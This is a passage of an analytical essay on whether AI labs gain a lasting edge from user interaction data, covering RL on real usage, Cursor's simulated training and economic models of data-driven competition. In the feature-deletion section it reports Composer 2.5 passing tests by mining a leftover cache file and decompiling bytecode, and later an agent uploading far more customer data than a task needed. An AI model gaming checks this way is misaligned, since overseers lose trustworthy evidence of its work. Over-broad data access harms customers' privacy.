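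Research on open models mostly supports this. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on each batch of its outputs for 4, 8 or 16 updates before producing a new batch. Average accuracy was lower at 16 updates than at 4 for every algorithm tested. In *BAPO* (2025), training also became less stable as the data got older.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A common way to reuse old outputs is to weight each one by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, and to limit the effect of outputs whose ratio falls outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. In experiments that reused outputs for up to 1,024 updates, widening this range to 0–5 restored strong learning early in training. Most of the trouble came from updates that pushed the model further away from bad outputs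 it had already become unlikely to produce. Better algorithms may therefore reduce the harm from training on old data, but they can't supply user reactions to mistakes that only the new model makes.

The strongest technical reason to release the newest model is that only a released model can get on-policy reactions from real customers. Other on-policy data doesn't have to come from users, since a lab can run its newest model in simulated sessions as often as it likes. Cursor did this for Composer 2, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping the samples close to on-policy as Cursor's main way of keeping training stable.

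The argument is much weaker if the lab trains on what users write rather than on their reactions to the model's work. A programmer's finished code can be a good training example for next year's model, whichever model helped her write it.

### Echo: learning from the code that users leave

Tencent uses finished code in this way to train the completion model in CodeBuddy, its coding assistant. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the code just before and after the cursor whenever the tool might make a suggestion. The system then tracks what the programmer writes between those two pieces of code until she moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. It treats whatever she has left there as the right answer, whether she accepted the tool's suggestion, corrected it, or ignored it and typed her own.

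She may have written many lines by then, so another language model trims the code to the next logical unit, such as a single line or function call. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords, and examples where it is unclear whether the tool should have suggested anything. The completion model then trains to predict the remaining code from the code around it.

The team started from a model with 6.7 billion parameters and used 50,000 of these examples. They compared the results with an earlier version that they had trained only on conventional data:

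| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, Tencent Cloud staff | 25.7% | 35.7% |
| Suggestions accepted, external users | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| Share of code written by the tool, Tencent Cloud staff | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Share of code written by the tool, external users | 36.1% | 40.6% |

These gains are far larger than Composer's. The share of code written by the tool also rose, so the higher acceptance rate didn't come just from making fewer suggestions. The results for external users suggest that the model learned more than the habits of Tencent's own programmers.

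It is less certain how much of the improvement came from user data. The staff figures cover five months in which Dong and colleagues repeatedly improved how they extracted, trimmed, filtered and mixed the examples. They kept the main dataset at 50,000 examples, so better processing explains much of the improvement over that period. They also don't describe randomly assigning users to the old and new models, so other product changes could have contributed.

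CodeBuddy had about 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who made an average of 273 completion requests each, or about 2.7 million a day in total. The 50,000 examples equal less than 2% of that. Many requests won't yield a usable example, but a company doesn't need Cursor's scale to use this method.

More data seemed to help. When the team increased the number of Python examples from 30,000 to 200,000, the model's completions generally became more similar to the reference answers, with some dips along the way. Dong and colleagues conclude that data from real use creates a "strategic moat" because it covers unusual tasks and private business logic that never appear online. They may be right about those rare cases, but 200,000 examples is a small number for a popular product, and the test doesn't show whether the gains would continue with millions of examples.

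Finished code can also be a bad example for a model. Dong and colleagues warn that a developer may have left in a quick workaround she meant to replace, and that a model could learn to write such workarounds.

### Results from other products

GitHub has trained Copilot on the interactions of Microsoft employees and reported "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages", but it gave no figures. On April 24, 2026, it also began to use data from individual plans unless the user opts out, but continued to exclude business plans. Like Anthropic's policy change, the change suggests that the company values the data.

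Google has published larger numbers for a version of Gemini that it adapted for its own engineers. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra et al., 2026) reports a blind A/B test with 29,000 developers, in which the adapted model needed 23% fewer rounds of conversation than the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers accepted 4.5% more of its code blocks, and the survival rate of accepted code in final submissions was 16.8% higher.

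Some of the training data recorded whether developers accepted, rejected or rewrote a model's code. But Google also trained on about a trillion tokens of internal code, documentation, code reviews and engineering records, and the test can't separate the effect of the developers' reactions from the effect of the other data. Much of the benefit probably came from learning Google's private libraries and build rules, which the standard model struggled with. A lab that sells a general coding agent would not get the same benefit from more users.

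A team can copy Cursor's training method and still lack the user reactions it depends on. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the open-source training framework RLinf, reproduced Tab's training, but the team had too little live use and relied on another language model's scores instead. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, slightly above that of a model over twenty times its size. The higher score doesn't show that programmers would have preferred the new suggestions.

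Microsoft's experience with Copilot gives more reason for caution. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how the company replaced three models for suggesting edits with one. The team used rules to pick training examples from records of developers' work, but this alone didn't improve the results. They concluded that a recorded outcome is useful evidence but not necessarily a good example to imitate.

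The reward came from a language model judge, calibrated against suggestions that people had accepted or dismissed. An agent compared the judge's verdicts with people's recorded reactions, looked for patterns in the mistakes, and rewrote the judge's instructions. After 24 rounds, the judge wrongly failed 8.4% fewer suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer. With this design, a fixed set of past reactions can guide a great deal of training without deploying the new model.

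Microsoft still needed live users to compare its models, because its internal benchmarks only weakly predicted the results of A/B tests. It ran these tests on 24 candidates, and most of the tests lasted at least a week. The live tests also missed important faults. In one round, two candidates did well enough on both the benchmarks and the live measures, but further testing found that they made suggestions too often, duplicated code and inserted lines in the wrong place.

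The editor's design affected people's reactions as much as the model did. When Microsoft tested its final model without adapting the editor, dismissed suggestions rose by 12.2% compared with the previous system. With four changes to the editor, they fell by 10.1%, although that result was no longer significant after a correction for testing many measures. One of the changes, which stopped an ignored suggestion from reappearing in another form, reduced dismissals by 22.4% with the same model.

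### How much the gains amount to

Cursor gives no margins of error for Composer's 2–3% improvements, which are small enough that the details of the test matter. In Microsoft's published tests, the margin on the change in accepted suggestions was always more than 5%, so a 2% effect would have been indistinguishable from chance. Cursor may have tested on many more people, but outsiders can't check.

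Small gains could add up over many releases. Cursor doesn't say how many five-hour cycles its figures cover, but not every cycle can add that much. If edits persisted 2.28% more often after each cycle, the rate would rise more than 25-fold in a month, which is impossible for any plausible starting rate. Either the reported gains built up over many cycles, or later cycles add much less. In the second case, a lab that started a month late would lose far less, because it would get most of the benefit soon after starting.

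The gains also look modest next to those from other training. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5. Cursor credits Composer 2's performance to further pretraining on code and reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports using 25 times as many synthetic tasks for the next version. Benchmark scores and the persistence of edits measure different things and can't be compared directly, but the evidence suggests that live reactions mostly refine skills the agent gained from other training. Knowledge of users still helps with the simulated training, since Cursor chose its tasks to reflect the most common uses of the product.

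Almost all these results come from companies evaluating their own products, often with a measure close to the one they trained on. Tab's reward depended on acceptance, for example, so a higher acceptance rate shows that the training worked but is weaker evidence that programmers finished their work sooner. Google's survival rate is more informative because it tracks whether the code remains in the final submission.

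Live reactions may become more valuable as agents take on longer tasks. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect users to check on future agents only every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be clearer because users will be judging finished work. It will also be rarer, so a lab will need more users or longer cycles to fill the large batches this training requires.

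## What can replace a lab's own user data

Even if user data were very useful, a lab would have no reason to hurry a release to get it if something else would improve the model just as much. The second link of the claim assumes that nothing else would. Cursor is a good test of that assumption because it has plenty of user data but trained its later agents mainly in simulated coding sessions.

### Tasks that a program can check

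When a program can check whether a model has succeeded, the lab doesn't need a user's opinion, but it still needs tasks that are neither too easy nor impossible. Partway through training, Cursor's Composer 2.5 was solving most of the problems it was given, so Cursor began selecting and creating harder ones as training went on. Cursor says it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2, but doesn't give the number of tasks or their share of the training.

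One way of creating them is called feature deletion:

1. Cursor takes a real codebase that comes with a large set of tests.
2. An agent deletes code so that a particular feature disappears and everything else still works.
3. Composer has to write the feature again.
4. The tests for that feature determine the reward.

A single well-tested codebase can yield many such tasks without exposing customers to the failed attempts. The weakness is that the model only has to pass the tests. In one case, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature of the function it was supposed to rebuild. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found these tricks with monitoring agents, as there were no users to report them.

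Checkable tasks also tend to be clearer than real requests. CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, has a median task description of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Its median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for the public benchmarks. In one task, an engineer complains that a program reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded. The agent has to trace this to a bug in a build tool, using logs full of unrelated warnings. A model that has practised only on clearly specified problems may be poor at such tasks.

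Cursor tried to match its training tasks to the most common uses of its product, but doesn't say where it got the tasks. If some came from customers' sessions, then this substitute for interaction data is partly interaction data itself.

Some researchers raise a more basic objection, that this kind of training mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally and teaches it little that is new. If they are right, the average score should rise during training while the score for the best of several attempts stays flat. Both scores rose for Composer 2, so the objection doesn't seem to apply to it, at least on the tasks Cursor used.

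### Written rules, model judges and simulated users

Programmers also care about things that tests don't measure, such as how long they wait and whether the code is readable. A lab could learn these preferences from users' live reactions, but it can also write them into the reward by hand, as Cursor did with many of them for Composer 2. The model gained reward for good style and communication, and lost it for faults such as leaving items unfinished on its own to-do list. The team could also add rewards during training to discourage new bad habits it noticed, such as long trains of thought in code comments.

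The rule for speed shows how far a lab can get this way. Users resent extra work on an easy request much more than on a hard one, so Cursor subtracted a penalty of the form

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $x$ is a weighted total of the model's effort, including the text it writes while thinking and the number of tools it calls, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. The cost of a little more effort is the slope, $(1+kx)^{-q}$, which starts at 1 and falls as $x$ grows. With $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, for example, the first unit of effort costs 0.83 and the hundredth costs 0.10. Composer therefore learned to be quick when a few steps would do, without giving up on problems that needed hundreds. Cursor needed to know that people are impatient, but it didn't need a million impatient people to train on.

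For Composer 2.5, Cursor also found a replacement for users' written complaints. If the model calls a nonexistent tool once in a session with hundreds of tool calls, the mistake will barely affect the final reward. So Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a reminder of the available tools, and trains the model to respond without the hint as it would with it. Kleine Buening and colleagues did much the same with real users' complaints. Cursor applied its version to coding style and communication, the very areas where user reactions ought to have an advantage.

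Someone still has to decide what deserves a hint, and labs often leave this to a model that acts as judge, which is cheap and fast but unreliable in some cases. The judges that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested often failed to prefer a reply that had fixed a real user's complaint. Microsoft reduced its judge's errors by comparing the judge's verdicts with recorded reactions from Copilot users. This would have been harder for a lab with no users, but Microsoft could keep using the same records without releasing anything new.

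A model can also play the user. The lab gives it a goal and some preferences, and it makes requests, complains and changes its mind as a customer might. But a simulated user behaves only in ways that its designer anticipates or its underlying model predicts. Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked the assistant for failed work because Kongsilp had designed the simulation to hide the outcome from them. A lab that hadn't thought to hide the outcome would probably have built customers who always knew whether they had received their refund, and would have missed the problem until release.

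### Paid experts and a lab's own staff

Unlike most users, experts can say exactly where a long answer went wrong. The largest reasoning gain in Jin and colleagues' experiments depended on annotators who had checked solutions line by line. Experts can also be useful for matters of taste. Meta made paid annotators' preferences the main reward for its AI characters, even though the characters had an enormous number of users.

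Using annotators has two disadvantages. Each judgement costs money, and the Meta team's reward model soon became unreliable without recent judgements. An annotator also can't find out whether a stranger's difficult email worked, even if she can judge whether the reply to the stranger's question about it reads well.

Employees are closer to real customers, because they use the product for their own work. CursorBench came from Cursor's engineers, GitHub trained Copilot on the interactions of Microsoft staff, and Google tested its adapted Gemini with 29,000 of its own developers. A large company can get on-policy reactions from thousands of working programmers before it releases the model to the public. This weakens the best technical reason to release early, which was the need for those reactions.

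Collecting data from staff use works less well for small companies, which have too few employees, and for products whose users have little in common with the staff. Software engineers are fairly typical customers for a coding agent but much less typical of people who want a companion or advice about a custody dispute.

### How far simulated training took Composer

Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released for anyone to download. Cursor trained it further on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then in simulated sessions. These scores are all from Cursor's own tests:

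| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5 | 42.7 | 66.9 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 |

On CursorBench, Composer 2 beat its starting model, Kimi K2.5, by 25 points and overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of programming problems, was smaller and may be close to zero, since Kimi K2.5 had a reported score of 73.0 outside Cursor's software.

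CursorBench favors Composer, which Cursor trained with the same tools and on tasks chosen to resemble Cursor's typical work. But its successor, Composer 2.5, also scored near the top in independent tests. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Composer 2.5 scored 63 on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, compared with 67 for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 65 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both at high settings. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, while Opus 4.7 cost $4.14 at its maximum setting.

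It is harder to tell what the extra synthetic tasks contributed. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on CursorBench, only about two points more than Composer 2, but Cursor regularly updates the benchmark, so the two scores may not be comparable. Cursor also changed other parts of the training, and it hasn't disclosed what data it used for further pretraining and fine-tuning, which could include customers' sessions.

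A lab can bring a coding agent close to the frontier without live user reactions. It still needs some idea of what customers ask for. Records of how people used older models can supply that, though a company without users would have struggled to get it.

Simulating user sessions also takes a lot of computing power. Each session runs on its own virtual machine, and Cursor's system manages hundreds of thousands of them in a single cluster. Cursor had plenty of users, but according to Techzine, it said a shortage of computing power had limited its training.

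### Comparisons on the same model

Composer can't show what would have happened if real sessions had replaced the simulated ones. The ideal experiment would train the same model twice, once on real conversations and once on an equal amount of synthetic or expert data.

Some of the chat experiments come close. Jin and colleagues kept the users' requests and varied only the source of the improved replies. Using the users' follow-ups made almost no difference on a standard test, but it added nearly 6 points when the judge took a particular user's point of view. Liu and colleagues found that using the complaints worsened results on long, realistic requests. *WildReward* provides better evidence for user feedback, since a reward model trained on that feedback matched or beat conventional ones.

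So a model can often replace users as a source of corrections, unless the aim is to suit a particular person. But these experiments all took their requests from real conversations, and they don't show how much a lab would lose if it had to invent the requests too.

### Copying a rival's model

A lab can also train its model to imitate a better one. This can work extremely well for a lab that is behind, as it did for the small Mistral model trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini. Imitation may also pass on some of the benefit of the rival's user data. If one assistant became concise through training on millions of user ratings, another can learn to be concise by training on its replies.

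Imitating a rival's model is much less useful to a lab that is already ahead, and the rival can try to prevent it. OpenAI said it would end access to its models through Cursor on November 12, 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Cuts Cursor Off from its Models*, which cites CNBC. The market research firm IDC (2026) argues that OpenAI's outputs in Cursor could have been valuable training data for Grok, SpaceX's family of models. A coding tool produces huge numbers of these outputs in structured workflows, and the risk to OpenAI is greater when the customer owns a competing model. This is an analyst's assessment of the risk, not evidence that SpaceX had trained on OpenAI's outputs.

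### Labs that had less user data

Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only with the user's explicit permission, yet its Claude models were among the best for coding by then. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in October 2025, scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored only slightly higher, at 74.9%, although OpenAI had far more users. Haiku came out within days of the deadline for existing users to choose whether Anthropic could train on their chats, so it can't have learned much from the new data.

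Those scores are weaker evidence than they look. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites the benchmark as one that makes models seem closer in ability than they are, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on it after finding that leading models could reproduce solutions from memory. Anthropic also had some user data, from people who opted in or sent feedback, and it could learn from business customers what to work on. Checkable tasks also work best in coding. Anthropic's success shows that a lab could reach the front in coding without training on most consumers' chats, but the company's decision to change its policy suggests that those chats might still have helped.

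The other comparison is with developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Much of the use of these models happens on other companies' computers, where the developer can't record it. Even so, these models can come fairly close to closed ones. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi K2.5 was 11 points behind Opus 4.6 in Cursor's tests and 5 points behind according to the two developers' own figures.

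A shortage of user data probably explains only part of the gap, because Chinese labs also have less access to advanced chips. But the gap might be wider if open-weight developers couldn't imitate closed models. Its size could therefore overstate or understate how much user data matters. Benchmarks like this one also measure only skill, so a lab could keep up on them and still be well behind on tone, where the evidence for the value of user data is strongest.

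Results on CursorBench hint at this. On the benchmark's short, vague requests, Kimi K2.5 was 22 points behind Opus 4.6, about twice the gap that Cursor measured on SWE-bench Multilingual. The gap may be wider because Moonshot had seen fewer real coding sessions, because models had learned some of the public SWE-bench problems in training, or because points on CursorBench are easier to gain and lose. Whatever the cause, Cursor closed the gap on CursorBench by training the same model further, mostly in simulation.

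### Buying the data

A lab that lacks user data can try to buy some. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, has discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train Grok. In Europe, a failed company can't sell data it never had the right to sell. Old business records are also a limited substitute, since most won't contain anyone's reactions to an AI model.

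SpaceX got much better data by buying Cursor. An April 2026 agreement gave Cursor computing power and gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock. SpaceX exercised that right in June and completed the purchase in August.

SpaceX said in its prospectus that Cursor's place in programmers' daily work "generates valuable developer interaction data", including prompts, rounds of revision and software design decisions, and that it expected this data to improve Grok. It also expected to distribute its models through Cursor and to gain demand for its computing power. In *SpaceX acquires Cursor to bolster xAI and court AI developers*, Lee (2026) lists business customers and developer communities among the assets, alongside the code data.

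Each company emphasized what it lacked. When the deal closed, Cursor wrote about access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" and the cheaper, stronger models this would allow, and didn't mention data.

The $60 billion price covered more than Cursor's data. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, wrote that SpaceX was paying for Cursor's model, its data flywheel and its distribution. Cursor also had annualised revenue of about $2 billion. SpaceX would have owed Cursor $10 billion in fees if it had walked away, so going ahead cost it $50 billion more, about the valuation at which Cursor was reportedly already raising money. SpaceX may privately have valued the data at many billions, but that can't be determined from the price.

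The first results came before the purchase was complete. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* describes a model that the two companies trained together on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", which recorded real developers working with agents. This is the best counterexample to the idea that simulation has made user data unnecessary, because a company that knew how to train on synthetic tasks still chose to use its customers' sessions at the scale of pretraining.

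Grok 4.5 came out in July. SpaceXAI, as the AI unit is now called, said that it beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models on speed, price and performance, but not their largest and latest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In August, Musk told Cursor's staff that the unit had fallen behind its competitors, The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reported. So trillions of tokens of interaction data did not make Grok the leading model. The data may still have helped a lot, since Grok had long been weak at coding. But the companies also added scientific problems, research papers and reinforcement learning, and they published no version without the Cursor data for comparison.

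The case also counts against the claim because SpaceX could train on a vast record of real use without first releasing a Grok model to attract users. Cursor had collected the sessions in a tool that offered OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as well as its own. Few labs can spend $60 billion to avoid an early release, but many could license data or form a partnership, as SpaceX and Cursor did at first.

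A lab that buys a company still needs permission from that company's customers to train on their data. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor engineers found a potential problem in the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal agent that Cursor was developing for SpaceX. An investigation alone doesn't establish that confidential data reached SpaceX or that anyone trained on it.

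In a separate incident in July, SpaceXAI deleted customer data after its coding agent, Grok Build, uploaded far more than it needed. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes a test in which a task that required 192 kilobytes led to an upload of 5.1 gigabytes. It was unclear whether anyone had accessed the data. Business customers who worry about such incidents can refuse to share their sessions or switch tools. If they did, a buyer would have paid for a supply of data that was already shrinking.

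## When user data gives a firm a lasting lead

User data can put a lab ahead of its rivals by improving its model, but the lead is worth little if rivals can catch up within months. Economists studied a version of this problem in manufacturing decades before anyone trained an AI model on its users' reactions.

### Learning from production

Learning-by-doing is improvement in cost or quality that comes from accumulated production or use. Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, treated this experience as a source of technical progress, whereas earlier growth theories had assumed that progress came with time. According to *Arrow’s ‘Learning by Doing’ and Complexity Economics*, Arrow concluded that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. Spence (1981), in *The Learning Curve and Competition*, modelled competition between firms whose unit costs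 depend on how much they have already produced.

Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2017), in *How Efficient is Dynamic Competition*, write the learning curve as

$$c(e)=\kappa\rho^{\log_2 e}$$

where $e$ is the firm's experience, starting at 1, $\kappa$ is the cost of its first unit, and $\rho$ is the fraction of the cost that remains each time experience doubles. If $\kappa$ is \$100 and $\rho$ is 0.8, the first unit costs \$100, the second \$80, the fourth \$64 and the eighth about \$51. Eventually the firm has learned all it can and the cost stops falling.

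A firm on this curve that sells its first unit for \$90 loses \$10, but its next unit costs \$20 less to make. It therefore has a reason to charge less and sell more than it would if it considered only today's profit. It also has a reason to keep sales from its rival, because the rival learns less when it sells less.

Releasing a model early can attract users to learn from, much as pricing a product low can. A lab that releases a month sooner may give up some polish, reputation or testing, but it gains a month of user data. Besanko and colleagues found that competition through low prices wastes fairly little. In over 65% of the cases they computed, the loss was less than 10% of the maximum value the industry could create. This finding gives no reassurance about early releases, because a low price costs the firm money and benefits its customers, but if a lab gets early users by testing less,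 those users and other people bear part of the risk.

A lead gained this way may or may not grow. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, studied two firms that sell somewhat different products to a series of buyers. The leader's chance of winning the next sale rises with its lead if the firms care very little or very much about future profits, but it may not otherwise. When it does, the possibility of learning benefits society but leaves the firms worse off, because each gives away much of the future profit through low prices to get ahead. AI labs could likewise all lose money in a race for user data while none is willing to drop out.

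### When a firm with less data can win

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, a working paper that they published in its final form in 2023, adapted this theory to firms that learn from customer data. Three things change:

- Learning makes the product more valuable to customers instead of cheaper to make, so the winner can raise its price over time where a manufacturer would cut it.
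- A firm can improve the product for one customer using that customer's own history.
- An online product can improve while people are still using it.

In the basic version, an incumbent and an entrant compete on price in every period, and customers all choose whichever offers them more. A product's value is $s+f(N)$, where $s$ is its value without any customer data and $f(N)$ is what the firm has added by learning from $N$ periods' worth of customers. The entrant wins if its product's advantage without data, $s_E-s_I$, is at least

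$$\Delta=(1-\delta)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\delta^j\left[f_I(N_I+j)-f_E(N_E+j)\right]$$

The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the firms value a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. $\Delta$ is thus a weighted average of the incumbent's current and future advantage from data, calculated as if each firm were to win all the customers from now on.

Suppose the two products are equally good without data. Data has added \$10 to the value of the incumbent's product and can add no more. It has added only \$4 to the entrant's, but would add another \$2 after each period in which the entrant won the customers, up to a total of \$16. If $\delta$ is 0.9, the weighted average is \$10 for the incumbent and about \$12.40 for the entrant, so the entrant wins by charging less than its costs until it has caught up. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the entrant's average is only about \$6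 and the incumbent keeps the market.

Now suppose both products must be free. The entrant can no longer pay customers to use a worse product, so they choose the incumbent's, which is \$6 better today. The entrant then never gets the data that would have made its product better than the incumbent's. Free AI assistants aren't quite in this position, since a lab can still attract people with higher usage limits or access to a larger model. But when prices can't fall further, current quality matters more, and a lab can raise it by releasing a better model sooner.

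A substitute for user data erodes a lead only if it teaches the follower things that the leader learned from users. Many of the rules that Cursor wrote by hand into Composer's rewards seem to do this. By contrast, if synthetic data added \$5 to both products at every stage, the \$5 would cancel in the formula and $\Delta$ would stay the same.

Learning curves can also start slowly, because a firm needs a certain amount of data before it can do anything useful with it. Hagiu and Wright show that if neither firm has reached that point, a technical advance that brings both closer to it favours the one with more data, because its advantage arrives sooner. They also show that once both are past that point, an advance that brings both closer to the end of the curve favours the one behind.

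A follower that expects to get the leader's data later has less reason to compete for customers now. Hagiu and Wright find that laws forcing firms to share data can leave customers worse off, because the follower offers smaller discounts while it waits. The same reasoning should apply to a lab that expects to buy data or imitate a rival's model, so such expectations would slow the race.

### Learning across users and within one user

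In the basic case, a firm uses data from all its customers to improve the product for everyone, as Google Maps does with traffic data. Hagiu and Wright call this across-user learning. With within-user learning, a customer's data improves the product only for that customer, as when a thermostat learns what temperature someone likes.

The condition for winning is the same for across-user and within-user learning, but the winner earns more from across-user learning. With across-user learning, one person's choice makes no difference to how much a firm learns from millions, so she takes the better offer today. With within-user learning, a customer who looks ahead knows that staying with one firm will make it harder to leave, so she demands a lower price in advance. If she doesn't look ahead, the firm earns as much as it would from across-user learning.

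Customers' expectations about each other start to matter when a product learns in both ways. Someone who plans to stay with an assistant for years, because it will get to know her, also wants it to be the one that most other people will be teaching. If everyone expects the incumbent to win, it can win with a worse product. For two free products that start with no data, Hagiu and Wright find that the entrant then has to be better by at least

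$$\delta\min\{A,W\}$$

where $A$ is the value of what a firm learns from everyone else and $W$ is the average value, over time, of what it learns about the customer herself. If $A$ is \$2, $W$ is \$10 and $\delta$ is 0.9, the incumbent's protection is worth \$1.80, and better memory would not increase it. If either kind of learning is worth nothing, expectations give no protection at all.

### When the market goes to one firm

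Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a more worrying result. In their model, user data doesn't improve the product directly but makes the next improvement cheaper. The firms take turns to improve their products, and an improvement of size $x$ costs

$$c(x,D)=\frac{\gamma x^2}{2}+\alpha x(1-D)$$

where $D$ is the firm's share of customers in the previous period, $\alpha$ measures how much user data matters, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly larger improvements become more expensive.

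With $\alpha=0.4$ and $\gamma=1$, an improvement of 0.5 costs 0.165 for a firm with 80% of the customers and 0.285 for a rival with 20%. The leader can therefore improve more, which wins it more customers and makes its next improvement cheaper. Over a long enough period, one firm takes the whole market from almost any starting point.

After that, neither firm does much to improve, because the loser knows that the winner could match any improvement at lower cost, and the winner no longer has a serious competitor. A new firm that relies on user data and has no cost advantage needs more than half the market immediately after its first investment, or it will eventually lose. Even a firm with better technology may decide not to enter.

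The two theories differ in these assumptions:

| | Hagiu and Wright | Prüfer and Schottmüller |
|---|---|---|
| What user data does | Makes the product more valuable | Makes the next improvement cheaper |
| Limit to the benefit | Usually a ceiling on learning | No ceiling on quality |
| Which data counts | All data collected so far | Only the previous period's |
| What firms choose | Prices | How much to improve |
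| How a firm that is behind can win | By charging less while it learns | By having much lower costs of improvement |

One firm serves everyone in Hagiu and Wright's basic model too, but only because customers all have the same tastes. The more important difference between the models is whether quality has a limit. If it does, and the follower keeps some customers, the follower will eventually reach that limit too and the leader's advantage will disappear. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that an upper bound on quality would change their result in this way.

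They also considered what happens when a product gets worse unless the firm keeps improving it, for instance because tastes change. If quality falls by the same percentage for both firms, the better product loses more and the gap shrinks. One firm is still certain to take over if

$$\mu\left(\mu+\frac{\alpha}{2\gamma}\right)>1$$

where $\mu$ is the fraction of quality that survives from one period to the next. With $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.4$, the condition holds as long as quality falls by less than about 9.5% per period. With $\alpha=0.02$, which means that user data makes improvement only slightly cheaper, a fall of just 0.5% is enough to break it. Imitation should work in a similar way, since a lab that is further behind has more to copy. So the theory gives a strong reason to expect one winner when user data matters a lot, and hardly any when it matters a little. Most of the gains in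 skill that researchers have measured from user data are small.

### What ten times as much data is worth

Suppose a leader always has ten times as much data as its rival. If quality is $b\ln N$, where $N$ is the amount of data and $b$ is a constant, the gap is $b\ln 10$, or about $2.30b$, however much data they have. If quality is instead $N/(N+1)$, which can never exceed 1, the gap shrinks as both firms grow:

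| Leader's data | Rival's data | Gap if quality is $b\ln N$ | Gap if quality is $N/(N+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | $2.30b$ | 0.41 |
| 100 | 10 | $2.30b$ | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 100 | $2.30b$ | 0.009 |

On both curves, each extra unit of data adds less than the one before. On the first curve, these diminishing returns don't let rivals catch up, although people often argue that they will. The follower can count on catching up only if there is a ceiling or the leader stops getting ten times as much new data.

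A head start alone doesn't keep the ratio at ten. If the leader has 10 units and the rival has 1, and each then collects 9 more, they have 19 and 10. Even on the first curve, the gap falls from $2.30b$ to $0.64b$. So a lab that starts early keeps its lead only if it continues to attract more users than its rivals. Much of the evidence on which curve is more accurate comes from search engines.

A small gap in measured quality can still be worth a lot of money. *Is knowledge power*, a plain-language article by Hagiu and Wright for the consultancy Oxera, gives the example of driver-assistance systems, where going from 99% to 99.99% accuracy may be worth more than all the earlier progress because mistakes can kill. The same could apply to AI agents. Suppose an agent trained on $N$ units of data has an $N/(N+1)$ chance of getting each step of a task right, and must get all 20 steps right to finish.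 A leader with 100 units of data would get a single step right 99% of the time, compared with 91% for a rival with 10 units, but the leader's agent would finish the task 82% of the time and the rival's only 15%.

This is probably the best argument that user data could give an AI lab a large advantage even late in the learning curve. But it holds only if user data makes agents more reliable at each step, and Composer's gains from live training were small.

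### How quickly a lead in AI wears out

Hagiu and Wright argue in the Oxera article that a firm can't get a lasting advantage from data that soon goes out of date. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, however, one firm takes over even though all data is useless after one period. The leader has more customers than its rival, so it gets more new data in every period and doesn't need its old data. A large current user base can therefore become more valuable when data ages quickly, even though a stockpile of data becomes less valuable.

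AI labs have both kinds of data. Reactions to a particular model's replies soon become outdated, but finished code and even some old complaints can still improve newer models. A lead based on reactions should therefore last about as long as the lab keeps its users, while stored requests and finished work can remain useful after those users leave.

Writers on competition law disagree about which of these matters. *Contested Ground* (2025), from the consultancy Charles River Associates, counts data feedback loops among the reasons that earlier internet markets tipped towards one firm. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026), from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, calls such fears about generative AI overstated. Radsch argues in *Layered Data, Layered Power* (2026) that market power comes increasingly from controlling how future data is generated and who can access it,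 and less from owning large datasets. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model supports Radsch on this point. A regulator who looked only at how much data each lab holds could miss an advantage from having the most users today.

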